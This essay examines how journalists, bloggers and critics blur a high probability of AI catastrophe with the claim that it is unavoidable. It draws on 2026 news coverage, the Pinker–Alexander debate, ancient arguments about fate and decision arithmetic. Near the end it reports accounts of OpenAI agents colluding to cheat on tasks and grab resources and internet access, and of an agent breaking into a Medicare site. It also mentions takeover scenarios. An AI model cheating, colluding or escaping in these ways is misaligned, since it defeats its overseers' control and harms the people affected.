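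Sorting AI news by narrative also fails to separate the two positions. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, describes earlier work that divided the news into four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism (roughly, the view that faster technological progress is better), immediate societal risks, and balanced risks. A high estimate of the probability of doom and the claim that doom can no longer be averted would both count as existential risk.

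Other researchers measure the mood of news coverage. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) built an index of "AI anxiety" from headlines in European and American newspapers, but a headline can express great anxiety about a disaster that people could easily prevent. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found a cautious tone in three leading American dailies, which wrote more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures. A 2023 Columbia University study, cited in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, instead found extreme utopian and dystopian depictions in early coverage of generative AI. Coverage may have become calmer since then, or the two teams may have looked at different sorts of newspaper.

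In the master's dissertation *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horvathova studied British coverage of AI as an existential threat, but asked who promotes the idea and whose voices are missing. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) describes a review of 81 academic papers on existential risk that found many bold claims with little support, but the review covered scholars' claims rather than what the public hears.

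The closest anyone has come to measuring this confusion is probably the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, a study of coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. It found a recurring discourse of "open-ended technological inevitability". But that phrase describes the technology as inevitable, and "open-ended" suggests that the journalists left its outcome undecided.

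### Losing the "if"

Yudkowsky and Soares write in their book that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, a Vox article about the book, includes what looks like a careless summary of this claim. The writer says that, in their view, a superintelligence "would kill us all", and adds, "Not maybe. Pretty much definitely".

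In context, the phrase is accurate. The word "would" makes the claim conditional on someone building a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares are almost certain about what a superintelligence would do. A few sentences later, the writer drops the condition, giving Yudkowsky's odds as 99.5% and Soares's as above 95% without saying whether either figure assumes that a superintelligence is built. The writer then presents the claim as an unconditional forecast, reporting that Soares objects even to the word "risk" because "that's how sure he is that we're going to die".

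Immediately afterwards, Soares explains that people in a car heading for a cliff don't discuss "gravity risk", they shout at the driver to stop. The comparison implies that the driver still can. The writer also reports that Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop all efforts to build superintelligence, by bombing data centres if necessary, and that Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle. A reader of the whole passage should therefore understand that both men think people can still avoid the catastrophe. Someone who saw only the sentence about how sure Soares is would probably conclude that he thinks it is unavoidable.

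Campaigners also drop the condition. Wennerberg (2026) notes in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that the protest group Stop AI has carried posters reading "AI WILL KILL US ALL". The group's name implies the missing condition, "unless AI is stopped", and some of its members have been arrested for chaining themselves to OpenAI's gates, which suggests they think they can still affect the outcome. A poster has little room for qualifications, but critics can hardly be blamed for reading it literally.

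### From "could" to "will": the Coxon coverage

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 is a useful test because many outlets covered the same few sentences he wrote. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball quotes the main one, in which Coxon wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". "Could" is consistent with a probability of 5% or 95%, and the sentence leaves open whether anyone can prevent this outcome.

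Most of the early headlines about Coxon's warning kept the word "could", including Welch's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) and TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). Welch added that current staff agreed with Coxon. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) was more precise, reporting that some experts inside the labs feared a "double-digit risk" of extinction within a decade.

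Kanchwala (2026), in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, best separated the danger of AI from the claim that doom is inevitable. The report's opening summary presents Coxon's warning alongside his call for companies to coordinate and his argument that safety decisions shouldn't be left to them alone, so even readers who stop there learn that he thought something could be done.

Sharper versions appeared in opinion columns within a week. Siegler (2026), in *AI's "No Fate" Future*, complained that hardly a few hours went by without somebody at a leading lab saying that what they were building "is going to kill us all". That sentence links to a Bloomberg report about a Google DeepMind employee, and the report's web address contains "may kill us all". Siegler had turned a possibility into a prediction, but goes on to argue that nobody knows what will happen.

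In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) asked whether Silicon Valley's leaders really think that AI models are "likely" to "kill all humans", and attributed that warning to a senior Anthropic employee. The employee was evidently Evan Hubinger, who had written that they "could" and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Although "more than 10%" has no upper limit, somebody who thought extinction more likely than not would surely have said so.

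Both columnists overstated the probability, but neither wrote that nobody could prevent the catastrophe. Lennard's wording turns a fairly modest estimate into a high one, which is a different mistake from turning a high estimate into the claim that doom can no longer be averted. Siegler's "is going to" comes closer to the second mistake because it presents the catastrophe as certain.

Reporters may have been more accurate than columnists because they had a quotable sentence to put in the headline, but this is only a guess because there were so few articles.

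### One label for everybody

Wennerberg uses the term "AI prophets of doom" for people with very different views. They include Hubinger, the protesters from Stop AI, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2027* has an ending in which AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. They also include the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who thought there was maybe a 20% chance that within a year AI would stop people from living normally. That includes being dead or enslaved, but also living through a war that AI had helped start.

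Once everyone is given the same label, people start to mix up their estimates. To explain why researchers who sound calm seem strange to outsiders, Wennerberg imagines believing in "a 10-50% chance of human extinction next year". None of the people quoted had given that estimate. Hubinger's figure was for a decade, and Shlegeris's was for a much wider range of disasters.

They also disagree about what to do, though neither group has given up. Stop AI wants the companies to stop. According to Wennerberg, the AI Futures Project thinks a complete shutdown is unrealistic and would rather slow down and try to solve alignment before building superintelligence around 2040.

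Some people use "doomer" even more broadly. Korman (2026), writing after an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare website, argues in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that the AI labs' fixation on a coming "machine god" is making ordinary security dangers worse. The essay's web address contains the words "the doomers are the risk". In this sense, a company can be a doomer while racing to build the technology.

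According to *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, people worried about extinction first called their cause "AI safety", then switched to "AI alignment" when people with smaller concerns adopted the term. After the same thing happened to "AI alignment", Yudkowsky suggested "AI notkilleveryoneism". This history comes from one partisan and includes no count of how journalists or anyone else uses "doomer". Of the three names, only "AI notkilleveryoneism" might indicate whether the person using it thinks doom is avoidable, since not killing everyone is at least an aim.

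### When despair sounds like a forecast

A speaker's mood can also mislead people, as it did many readers of Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post in 2022. The Vox writer seems right to say that Yudkowsky looks on even the most well-intentioned safety efforts "with despair", but he despairs of making superintelligence safe in time. Someone can feel that way about alignment research and still campaign hard for governments to stop the companies.

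The Coxon coverage includes a milder example. The headline of Comic Sands' *Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Resigns Before Warning That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) keeps his "could" but describes his posts as an "alarming rant". The article's social media description is just "Is it already too late?" Coxon had been urging his former colleagues to change course, which suggests he thought it was not too late. Still, the question was written to get clicks, and a reader might take it as nothing more.

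People may think a speaker who sounds desperate has given up, but they may also doubt that a calm speaker believes the warning. Wennerberg thinks that Hubinger mentioned human extinction as if it were "a fun little factoid", and that Shlegeris buried it under dry qualifications. Wennerberg says most people would be frantic if they believed such numbers, so they have trouble believing that the researchers mean it. Either way, tone is poor evidence of whether the speaker thinks a treaty would work.

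### Is fatalism at issue between Pinker and Alexander?

Public debate hardly ever confuses the two positions. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander spent much of autumn 2026 arguing in public about AI doom, and they disagreed mainly about how intelligent machines can become and how dangerous that would be.

The exchange began on 20 September, when Alexander accused Pinker of calling people like him "paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates a spectator sport. He apologised for any offence but maintained that most "doomer scenarios" are preposterous, starting with the one in which an AI told to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material.

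Pinker argued that AI doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that his own argument needs only the simpler, ordinary sense of intelligence, in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He argued that later models will be more intelligent still, and that there is no good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human level.

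Alexander has the better record on this point. In 2022 he and Pinker discussed language models that couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one. Alexander expected larger models to get past such failures, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 could do the sum, and Alexander notes that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. This is evidence about how capable AI will become, but people could still avert a catastrophe, or fail to, at any level of capability short of the point of no return.

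Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in November with the essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with the mass killing in *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped to write. Pinker makes clear that the killing comes from the scenario's "race" ending. He also gives Alexander's own estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity, which has ranged from one in five to one in three. Alexander doesn't even hold a high estimate as defined here, because he thinks humanity will more likely than not survive.

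Alexander also thinks people can improve those odds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, criticised him for opposing a strategy called "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", in which people quit the AI labs and sound the alarm. But Mowshowitz says Alexander clearly still supports a global pause and that his objection is to relying mainly or entirely on resignations and alarms. They disagree about which action would work best, which would make no sense if they thought nothing would work.

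Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical verdict in the novelist's voice, reaches much the same conclusion about what divides the two men. Robbins presents them as agreeing that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate but not ban it, and as disagreeing only about the nature of the machine. Robbins mocks Pinker's list of safeguards and Alexander's wish to limit computing power, but people could still do both. The claim that the two men agree on a ban oversimplifies Alexander's view, since Robbins also reports that he sees only two good futures, one where alignment research succeeds and one with a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours.

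Fatalism does come up briefly. The subheading of Pinker's first letter includes the warning that "doomerism may be counterproductive". In an earlier passage, quoted in *A detailed critique of one section*, he worried that people who expect the end of the world will see no point in trying to prevent it. He is concerned that warnings make people fatalistic, which is different from accusing Alexander of being a fatalist. Four days after the November essay, he made his case on a podcast. *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026) lists the questions as whether intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means, and where precise-sounding odds of extinction come from. None was about whether anyone could still prevent extinction.

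### Critics who would object anyway

We can test whether a criticism depends on the confusion by replacing the view being criticised with an accurate version and checking whether the criticism still works. If every AI researcher said, "There is a 10% chance of extinction, and an international agreement would prevent it," Lennard would have the same complaint. Her main point is that talk of extinction lets executives avoid addressing the known harms of their products, whatever they believe, at a time when the public has turned against data centres and AI in schools. She uses "likely" inaccurately, but she could correct that without changing her argument.

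Korman's complaint would also still hold, since ordinary hackers and badly secured agents are dangerous at any P(doom). So would that of the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes her work on an "AI panic", in which journalists play up possible extinction and neglect problems such as discrimination and AI's environmental impact. An experiment described by Huber found that apocalyptic warnings didn't make people less alert to present harms. That result challenges Weiss-Blatt's theory of how audiences react, but the theory doesn't depend on the warnings being fatalistic.

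Ball says the real counter-argument is about "the framing", not the probabilities. He thinks the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, partly by telling a story in which technical progress is practically a law of nature. He is objecting to a kind of fatalism about technology rather than doom, much like the view of Mechanize's founders that nobody can stop automation.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, groups the cynical explanations of the companies' warnings into three types: the companies are advertising how powerful their products are, distracting people from present harms, or trying to get governments to shut out smaller competitors. He answers that independent experts are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots would be very stupid. Both the accusations and his answers are about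 motives.

The backlash on social media after Coxon's resignation was also mostly about motives. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes accounts that accused people warning about AI of running a paid influence campaign, either for left-wing or "globalist" causes or to benefit OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston thinks industry insiders and political groups were behind much of this, but accepts that groups worried about AI are also well funded. If these accusations were typical of the criticism that autumn, explaining the difference between "likely" and "unavoidable" would have won over few critics.

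### Hearing "not inevitable" as "unlikely"

The reverse mistake is to conclude that doom isn't likely because it isn't inevitable. Soares said in October that the catastrophe isn't inevitable, which could mislead anyone who doesn't know how likely he thinks it is.

Gyges comes close to this mistake in *Against Doom & Pause AI*. The essay rejects the claim that sufficiently advanced AI will "almost certainly ('inevitably')" kill everyone, then proposes that AI is "roughly a normal science" like physics or biology, though perhaps more dangerous. Many views fall between these two positions. For example, someone could think that AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone, which is far from certain, but nobody would consider a branch of physics with those odds normal.

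Gyges doesn't rely on this step alone. Most of the essay is an annotated reading list of arguments that alignment is easier than pessimists expected, that language models pick up human values readily, and that AI needs too much electricity to improve itself explosively in someone's basement. If these arguments are right, they support a low estimate of the probability of doom, whereas showing only that catastrophe isn't certain would not.

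Gyges also treats "almost certainly" and "inevitably" as synonyms, and later describes the thesis to refute as "inevitable doom." But the people the essay argues against want a ban, which would be useless to them if they thought catastrophe could no longer be averted. Gyges even gives a reason to think a ban could work by pointing out that only about five companies do frontier research. This makes a dangerous project easier to watch for, and would make a halt easier to enforce.

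### What surveys ask

If journalists and bloggers confuse the two positions, their readers may too. We can't yet tell from surveys, because their questions tend to be about how likely or worrying a catastrophe is, and seldom about whether anyone could prevent it.

Alexander cites the 2024 round of AI Impacts' survey, in which over half of 1,580 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was therefore at least 10%, compared with 5% in 2023, though the two figures may come from different versions of the question. In the same survey, 72% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. Most presumably think the research could help prevent such outcomes, but some may want it for more ordinary problems, such as chatbots that give bad advice.

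A 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, which Pinker cited in the earlier passage, came a little closer. It asked whether people agreed that the world's future looks grim, so we have to focus on ourselves and those we love. However, it wasn't about AI, and people might agree because they think nothing will help or because they would rather leave the work to somebody else.

A pollster could ask about it directly:

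- AI will probably not cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.
- AI probably will cause this if things carry on as they are, but people could still prevent it.
- AI will cause this whatever anyone does.
- Don't know.

The pollster could then ask which of these answers MIRI would give. Anyone who chose the third for MIRI would have confused the two positions, whatever they believed themselves. Asking both questions would also show whether fatalists are more likely to think that MIRI is fatalist too.

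### How to get a real count

To count how often journalists confuse the two positions, a researcher would need to compare their articles with what their sources said. The articles alone aren't enough, since "Smith says we are all going to die" is accurate if Smith said that.

The first job is to draw a random sample of articles that attribute a claim about AI catastrophe to a named person or group, and to find the original statements. Articles that earlier studies put in the "existential risk" category would be a good place to start. Trained readers, usually called coders, would then answer the same questions about each original and each report, preferably without seeing the two side by side:

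| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| What would happen? | Extinction; permanent loss of control; something else; unclear |
| How likely is it? | "Could" or "may"; under 50%; over 50%; certain; not stated |
| On what condition? | If someone builds superintelligence; if governments don't act; another condition; none stated |
| By when? | A date or period; not stated |
| Can anyone still prevent it? | Yes; no; not stated |

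The main result would be how often the last answer changes from the original speaker's "yes" to "no". Coders should count omissions separately, because a short report that leaves out Coxon's call for coordination is incomplete but doesn't tell readers that coordination would fail. Siegler's sentence would count as raising the probability but not as changing the last answer.

The researcher would have to decide how much text to judge at once. The Vox article omits the condition in one sentence and corrects this in the next few, so coders would find an error if they judged each sentence separately, but probably not if they judged the whole article. Many people see only a headline or a preview on social media, so coders should judge those separately from the body.

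Two people should code each article independently, and the researcher should be careful about how to measure their agreement. Suppose the error is rare, each coder finds it in 5% of articles, and they give the same verdict on 95% of all articles. That sounds excellent. But the coders would agree on only half of the articles that each of them flagged, because nearly all their agreement is about articles with nothing wrong. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement they would reach by chance:

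κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, so κ is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most researchers would want higher agreement between the coders before trusting the count.

A sample of a few hundred articles could be enough. If coders found the error in 20 of 400 randomly chosen articles, the true rate would probably be between about 3% and 7%. If they found none in 300, the rate would probably be under 1%. Finding the original statements would take most of the time, particularly when one journalist quotes another.

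Even a careful count of articles would miss readers' own misunderstandings. To measure those, the researcher could have people read one of the articles and then ask them whether the person quoted thinks the catastrophe can still be prevented.

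## What does each position commit its holder to?

People who think doom is very likely should make different decisions from people who think nothing can avert it, though in some parts of life the difference is smaller than it looks.

| | High estimate | Locked-in claim |
|---|---|---|
| Does it make sense to try to prevent doom? | Yes, if some action would lower the risk by enough to justify its cost | No, though it may make sense to delay doom or make it less bad |
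| Which policies follow? | None, without further beliefs about what would work | None aimed at prevention |
| What evidence should change the view? | Anything that changes the chance of a halt, or the risk with or without one | A single available action that would clearly lower the risk |
| What does it imply for private life? | Distant savings are worth less, and time or money spent on prevention may do a lot of good | Savings for after the catastrophe are useless, and so are donations to prevent it |

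The claim that doom can no longer be averted is about whether catastrophe will come, not when. If a slowdown delayed human extinction by 15 years, eight billion people would gain up to 120 billion years of life in total. Someone certain of doom could therefore campaign for a slowdown as hard as anyone at MIRI. They could also try to influence which catastrophe happens, since most people would rather lose control of the future and live comfortably than die.

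### The Idle Argument

The ancient Greeks had an argument, called the Idle Argument, that effort is pointless whatever the future holds. Cicero, in *de Fato* (44 BC, translated 1914), uses the example of a sick person. According to the argument, the person is fated either to recover or not to recover, and the fated outcome will happen whether or not they call a doctor, so calling one is pointless. Cicero remarks that anyone who followed this reasoning would do nothing all their life.

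A similar argument can be made about AI. If AI is going to kill everyone, it will do so whether or not governments negotiate, and if it isn't, it won't, so there is no point in negotiating. This reasoning must be flawed, because it would also show that there is no point in wearing a seat belt. It applies equally whether someone's P(doom) is 1% or 99%.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected the argument. He replied that you may be fated to recover *because* you call the doctor, in which case you are also fated to call. He accepted that some events are fated whatever a person does, such as Socrates dying on a certain day. But if Laius is fated to father Oedipus, it makes no sense to add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman". Chrysippus called events linked in this way "confatal", meaning that they are fated together.

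According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reply is convincing, but it is much less clear exactly where the argument goes wrong without the word "fated". The key premise is then just "if you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor". A blog post, *'Idle Argument' Essay* (2005), gives the general form for any future event E and related action Φ: "If E will occur, then E will occur whether or not you Φ."

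One plausible diagnosis is that the argument uses "if" in two senses. In elementary logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever B is true. So if you will in fact recover, "if you call a doctor, you will recover" and "if you don't call a doctor, you will recover" both count as true. But in this sense they don't tell you what would happen if you acted differently. A patient who is going to recover because she calls a doctor might have died if she had stayed in bed. The premise would show that calling is pointless if "if" had its everyday meaning, but then the premise is false. It is true only in the logician's sense, which doesn't support that conclusion.

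MIRI's warning, like the prediction about Laius, depends on what people do. MIRI thinks that if superintelligence kills everyone, it will be because somebody built it, so it would make no sense to add "whether or not anybody builds it". Someone who thinks doom is locked in has to treat it like the death of Socrates, as something that will happen whatever anyone does.

### Why determinism isn't enough

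Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. It doesn't support the claim that doom can no longer be averted, because if determinism is true and humanity is going to survive, then survival is just as fixed. Either way, the outcome would come about partly through what politicians and engineers do. Someone who knows that the future is fixed still doesn't know which future it is, or what would have happened if people had acted differently.

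Cicero also reports the views of Carneades, a later philosopher who rejected the Stoic doctrine of fate. Carneades thought that even the god Apollo could predict an event with certainty only if its causes already existed in nature and were bound to produce it. His example was Marcellus, three times consul of Rome, who died at sea. It had always been true that Marcellus would die that way, but nothing made it certain beforehand, so Apollo could not have known it.

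Near the end of the book's surviving text, Cicero says that both sides accept a practical distinction. Once some causes are in place, we cannot prevent their effects, while other causes leave us able to shape what follows. A determinist can accept this too. Even if determinism is true of both a patient with an operable tumour and a patient with an incurable disease, surgery helps only the first.

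Anyone who says doom can no longer be averted needs evidence that causes of the first kind are already in place. They might show, for example, that AI agents had already spread to so many computers that nobody could remove them, and that they would take control whatever people did. The founders of Mechanize at least offer the right kind of evidence for their belief that nobody can stop automation, since their stories about simultaneous inventions concern what causes technologies to appear.

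### Does a high estimate call for a halt?

MIRI has a very high estimate of P(doom) and wants a halt, but wanting a halt doesn't follow from the estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives a halt a 5% chance and puts the risk of doom at 10% with a halt and 95% without one. If campaigners tripled the chance of a halt to 15%, her P(doom) would fall by 8.5 points. If alignment researchers instead cut the risk without a halt from 95% to 85%, it would fall by 9.5 points, because she thinks there is a 95% chance that their work will be needed. Which effort she should support depends on how much each would cost and how likely it is to succeed.

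In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill recommends "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many technical and political measures that each help a bit. Many of them would be easy, and they include ways to slow down an intelligence explosion. MacAskill doesn't hold a high estimate himself. He calls the risk of an AI takeover "high, but not extremely high", with 1–40% as an example, and says he has elsewhere given a range of 1–10%.

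MacAskill thinks that if Yudkowsky and Soares persuade people that only a global ban can help, those people may neglect easier measures and make bad tradeoffs, such as centralising AI development so much that a small group of humans could seize power. He wants governments to have the option of slowing AI down later, but he was unsure whether slowing it down now would be good. He leaned towards thinking that going a bit faster was mildly good, partly because society would recognise the danger sooner. He thinks how people manage an intelligence explosion matters much more than when it starts.

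Another commenter replied that MacAskill's easier wins aren't wins, because they wouldn't get the risk below 50%, let alone to a comfortable 0.1%. This is an odd test, because cutting the risk from 95% to 85% saves as many people in expectation as cutting it from 15% to 5%. The commenter would have a better argument if the measures had almost no effect on the risk, but that would need separate evidence.

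MacAskill asked for that evidence. He wanted to know how anyone could be so confident that present work is insufficient and that only a global moratorium would make a meaningful difference. The commenter asked in return how anyone could be confident enough in present work to think a moratorium unnecessary. But someone could think that alignment research probably won't be enough and that it still lowers the risk by ten percentage points. They would then have good reason to support both the research and a moratorium, unless one interfered with the other.

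MacAskill also points out that someone could logically think the risk is only 10% and that a global moratorium is the only way to reduce it, though he knew nobody who did. The forecaster Eli Lifland holds a view fairly close to this. Scott Alexander's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) gives Lifland's estimate as 35%, which may have changed since. Still, Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then try to negotiate a long slowdown. Lifland would resume development only if that failed and China's government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

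MIRI's demands may depend less on a high estimate of doom than its book suggests. Rob Bensinger, whose post MacAskill was answering, had thought MacAskill was broadly happy with the way things were going, but the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris told Bensinger this was a misreading. Bensinger then listed points on which he thought MacAskill and MIRI mostly agreed, including extensive monitoring of computing power and much more government involvement. He said these mattered far more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20–50% or higher. Shlegeris replied that MIRI had chosen to emphasise the stronger claim in its book, so critics could reasonably respond to that claim.

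### What if the only way out is very unlikely?

Suppose a forecaster believes that only a halt to AI development could save humanity, and that governments will almost certainly never agree to one. She can still say that doom is avoidable, but it is hard to see how her view differs in practice from fatalism.

MacAskill met someone who seems to have reasoned like this. The person took the risk of AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic funding for AI safety. But they thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, were sure this would never happen, and were annoyed by what they saw as a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's article in TIME contributed a lot to this view.

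A campaign that raises the chance of a halt from 5% to 15% is a useful test of this objection. The campaign will probably fail, since there is still an 85% chance that governments never agree to a halt. Yet it cuts P(doom) from 90.75% to 82.25%, which in a world of eight billion people saves 680 million lives in expectation. The chance of survival roughly doubles, from 9.25% to 17.75%.

Raising the chance of a halt from 5% to 6% is worth as much as raising it from 60% to 61%. The increase may be harder to achieve from a low starting chance, because a campaign with few supporters in government has more people to persuade. But it could also be easier if hardly anyone has tried. The objection assumes that nobody can change a small chance.

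One person's decision to join could still matter. If the campaign needed 100,000 people to raise the chance by ten percentage points, each of them would save an average of 6,800 lives in expectation, which is more than people save in all but a very few careers. The figure for any particular person could be much lower, especially if the campaign already had enough people, and nobody knows how many it would take.

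### Lives saved and log-odds

The expected number of lives an action saves is the number of people multiplied by the reduction in the probability of doom. A given reduction therefore saves the same number of lives in expectation whether the risk was high or low to begin with.

In his "Death with Dignity" post, Yudkowsky measured progress in log-odds instead. If p is the chance of survival, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds in bits are:

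log₂(p / (1 − p))

Every doubling of the odds adds one bit. The campaign raises the odds of survival from about 0.102 to about 0.216, a gain of about 1.1 bits.

A one-bit gain can save very different numbers of lives. Raising the chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million and raising it from 50% to about 67% are both gains of one bit, but the first saves 8,000 people in expectation and the second saves about 1.3 billion. A donor choosing between them should pick the second.

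Log-odds are more useful for measuring progress when several things all have to go right. Suppose humanity survives only if Washington agrees to a treaty, Beijing agrees too, and inspectors find a reliable way to catch cheats. Each has a 10% chance, and none affects the others, so the chance of survival is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Three teams then get to work, one after another, and each raises the chance of its own part to 50%:

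| Team | Chance of survival afterwards | Lives saved in expectation | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 0.5% | 32 million | 2.3 |
| Beijing | 2.5% | 160 million | 2.4 |
| Inspections | 12.5% | 800 million | 2.5 |

Measured by lives saved, the inspections team looks 25 times as successful as the Washington team. But it did so well only because the other two teams had already succeeded. If the teams had worked in the opposite order, the Washington team would have looked the most successful. Measured in log-odds, all three did about equally well. Log-odds also make the first team's achievement visible, which is easy to miss when the overall chance of survival rises only from almost zero to half a percent.

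Log-odds are useful for judging whether the work is making progress, but it would be a mistake to choose between risky plans by their average log-odds rather than by their overall probability of survival. Suppose one plan gives humanity a 15% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to leave it with a 60% chance or a 1% chance, for an overall chance of 30.5%. The second plan offers about twice the chance of survival, but its average log-odds are lower (about −3.0 bits, against −2.5 for the first) because log-odds fall steeply as a probability approaches zero.

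### When the objection succeeds

The objection is right if a halt is the only way to lower the risk and no available action changes the chance of a halt. Suppose governments will agree to a halt only after a particular kind of accident, and nothing anyone does beforehand affects whether they agree. The forecaster's P(doom) then stays at 90.75% whatever anyone does. She still thinks humanity has a 9.25% chance of avoiding doom, so she doesn't believe it is certain, but she has no more reason to campaign than the astronomers who can only watch the asteroid.

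Whether doom can still be averted can depend on whose actions are being considered. A shopkeeper in Ohio might correctly conclude that nothing she does will affect the chance of a halt to AI development. The president of the United States can't say the same, because he could propose one. If enough shopkeepers could change the president's mind by acting together, they have an available action, though none of them can take it alone.

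The commenter who answered MacAskill wrote that "we have to try" for a pause, whether or not it is realistic. That isn't enough to answer the objection, because trying is only worthwhile if it might make a difference, but the chance of that can be small. If the campaign had only a 1% chance of adding its ten points to the probability of a halt, and otherwise had no effect, it would still save 6.8 million lives in expectation. Estimates this rough could easily be off by a factor of ten, and a bad campaign could make a halt less likely. Even so, to show that campaigning is pointless, someone has to argue that its chance of helping is very close to zero or that it carries a serious risk of harm.

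### What evidence should change each view?

Someone who assigns doom a high probability should revise that estimate when they learn more about the chance of a halt, or about the risk with or without one. Bad news about one of these can outweigh good news about another. A single available action that would clearly lower the risk refutes the claim that doom can no longer be averted, but no single piece of bad news can prove that claim.

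Alexander's 2023 essay lists six questions that divide optimists from pessimists:

1. Will AI start pursuing a single goal relentlessly when it is about as clever as a human genius, or only when it is far cleverer?
2. Will AI systems work with each other against people?
3. Is it much easier to check a solution to alignment than to find one?
4. How hard is it to invent a weapon, such as self-copying nanomachines, that would let an AI kill everyone without needing human industry afterwards?
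5. Will AI improve gradually or in a sudden jump?
6. What will people do if they catch a few AI systems secretly working against them?

Events in 2026 partly answered some of these questions. On the second, Alexander had argued that AI systems would need to talk to each other extensively to plan a rebellion, so people would probably notice. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe swarms of OpenAI agents that summer working together to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access, arguing with each other and choosing leaders. By their account, agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, but the company didn't give even a partial public explanation until the end of July. This should make an optimist more worried about AI systems cooperating, though these agents don't seem to have been planning a rebellion, and people did eventually find out.

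In an essay reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, Mechanize's founders complain that the case for doom is unfalsifiable. They say that critics have no standard argument to answer, and they settle on Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to one. A prediction of extinction is hard to test directly, because nobody would be left to report that it was right. A prediction without a deadline is also hard to prove wrong, since believers can always say that the catastrophe is still coming. But some parts of the case can still be tested. Alexander's third and fifth questions, for example, are about things that researchers can observe before anyone builds a superintelligence.

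### Did anyone revise their estimate in autumn 2026?

Nobody with a high estimate seems to have published a new figure and attributed it to the political events of autumn 2026. Several people gave their views on those events, and one prominent executive said he had changed his mind about policy.

The executive was Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that over the last few months he had "become convinced" that companies must improve their models more slowly. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. This was a new view about what companies should do, and he didn't describe it as a change in the probability of doom.

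On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary safety commitments. It also reports the launch of Team Human, a movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. If Wheeler is right, the accord gives little reason for someone who thinks only a halt can help to lower their estimate of the probability of doom.

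In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable, and would delay one large training run by six weeks. He also repeated that he thought pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction, but estimated that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He expected the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, to put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

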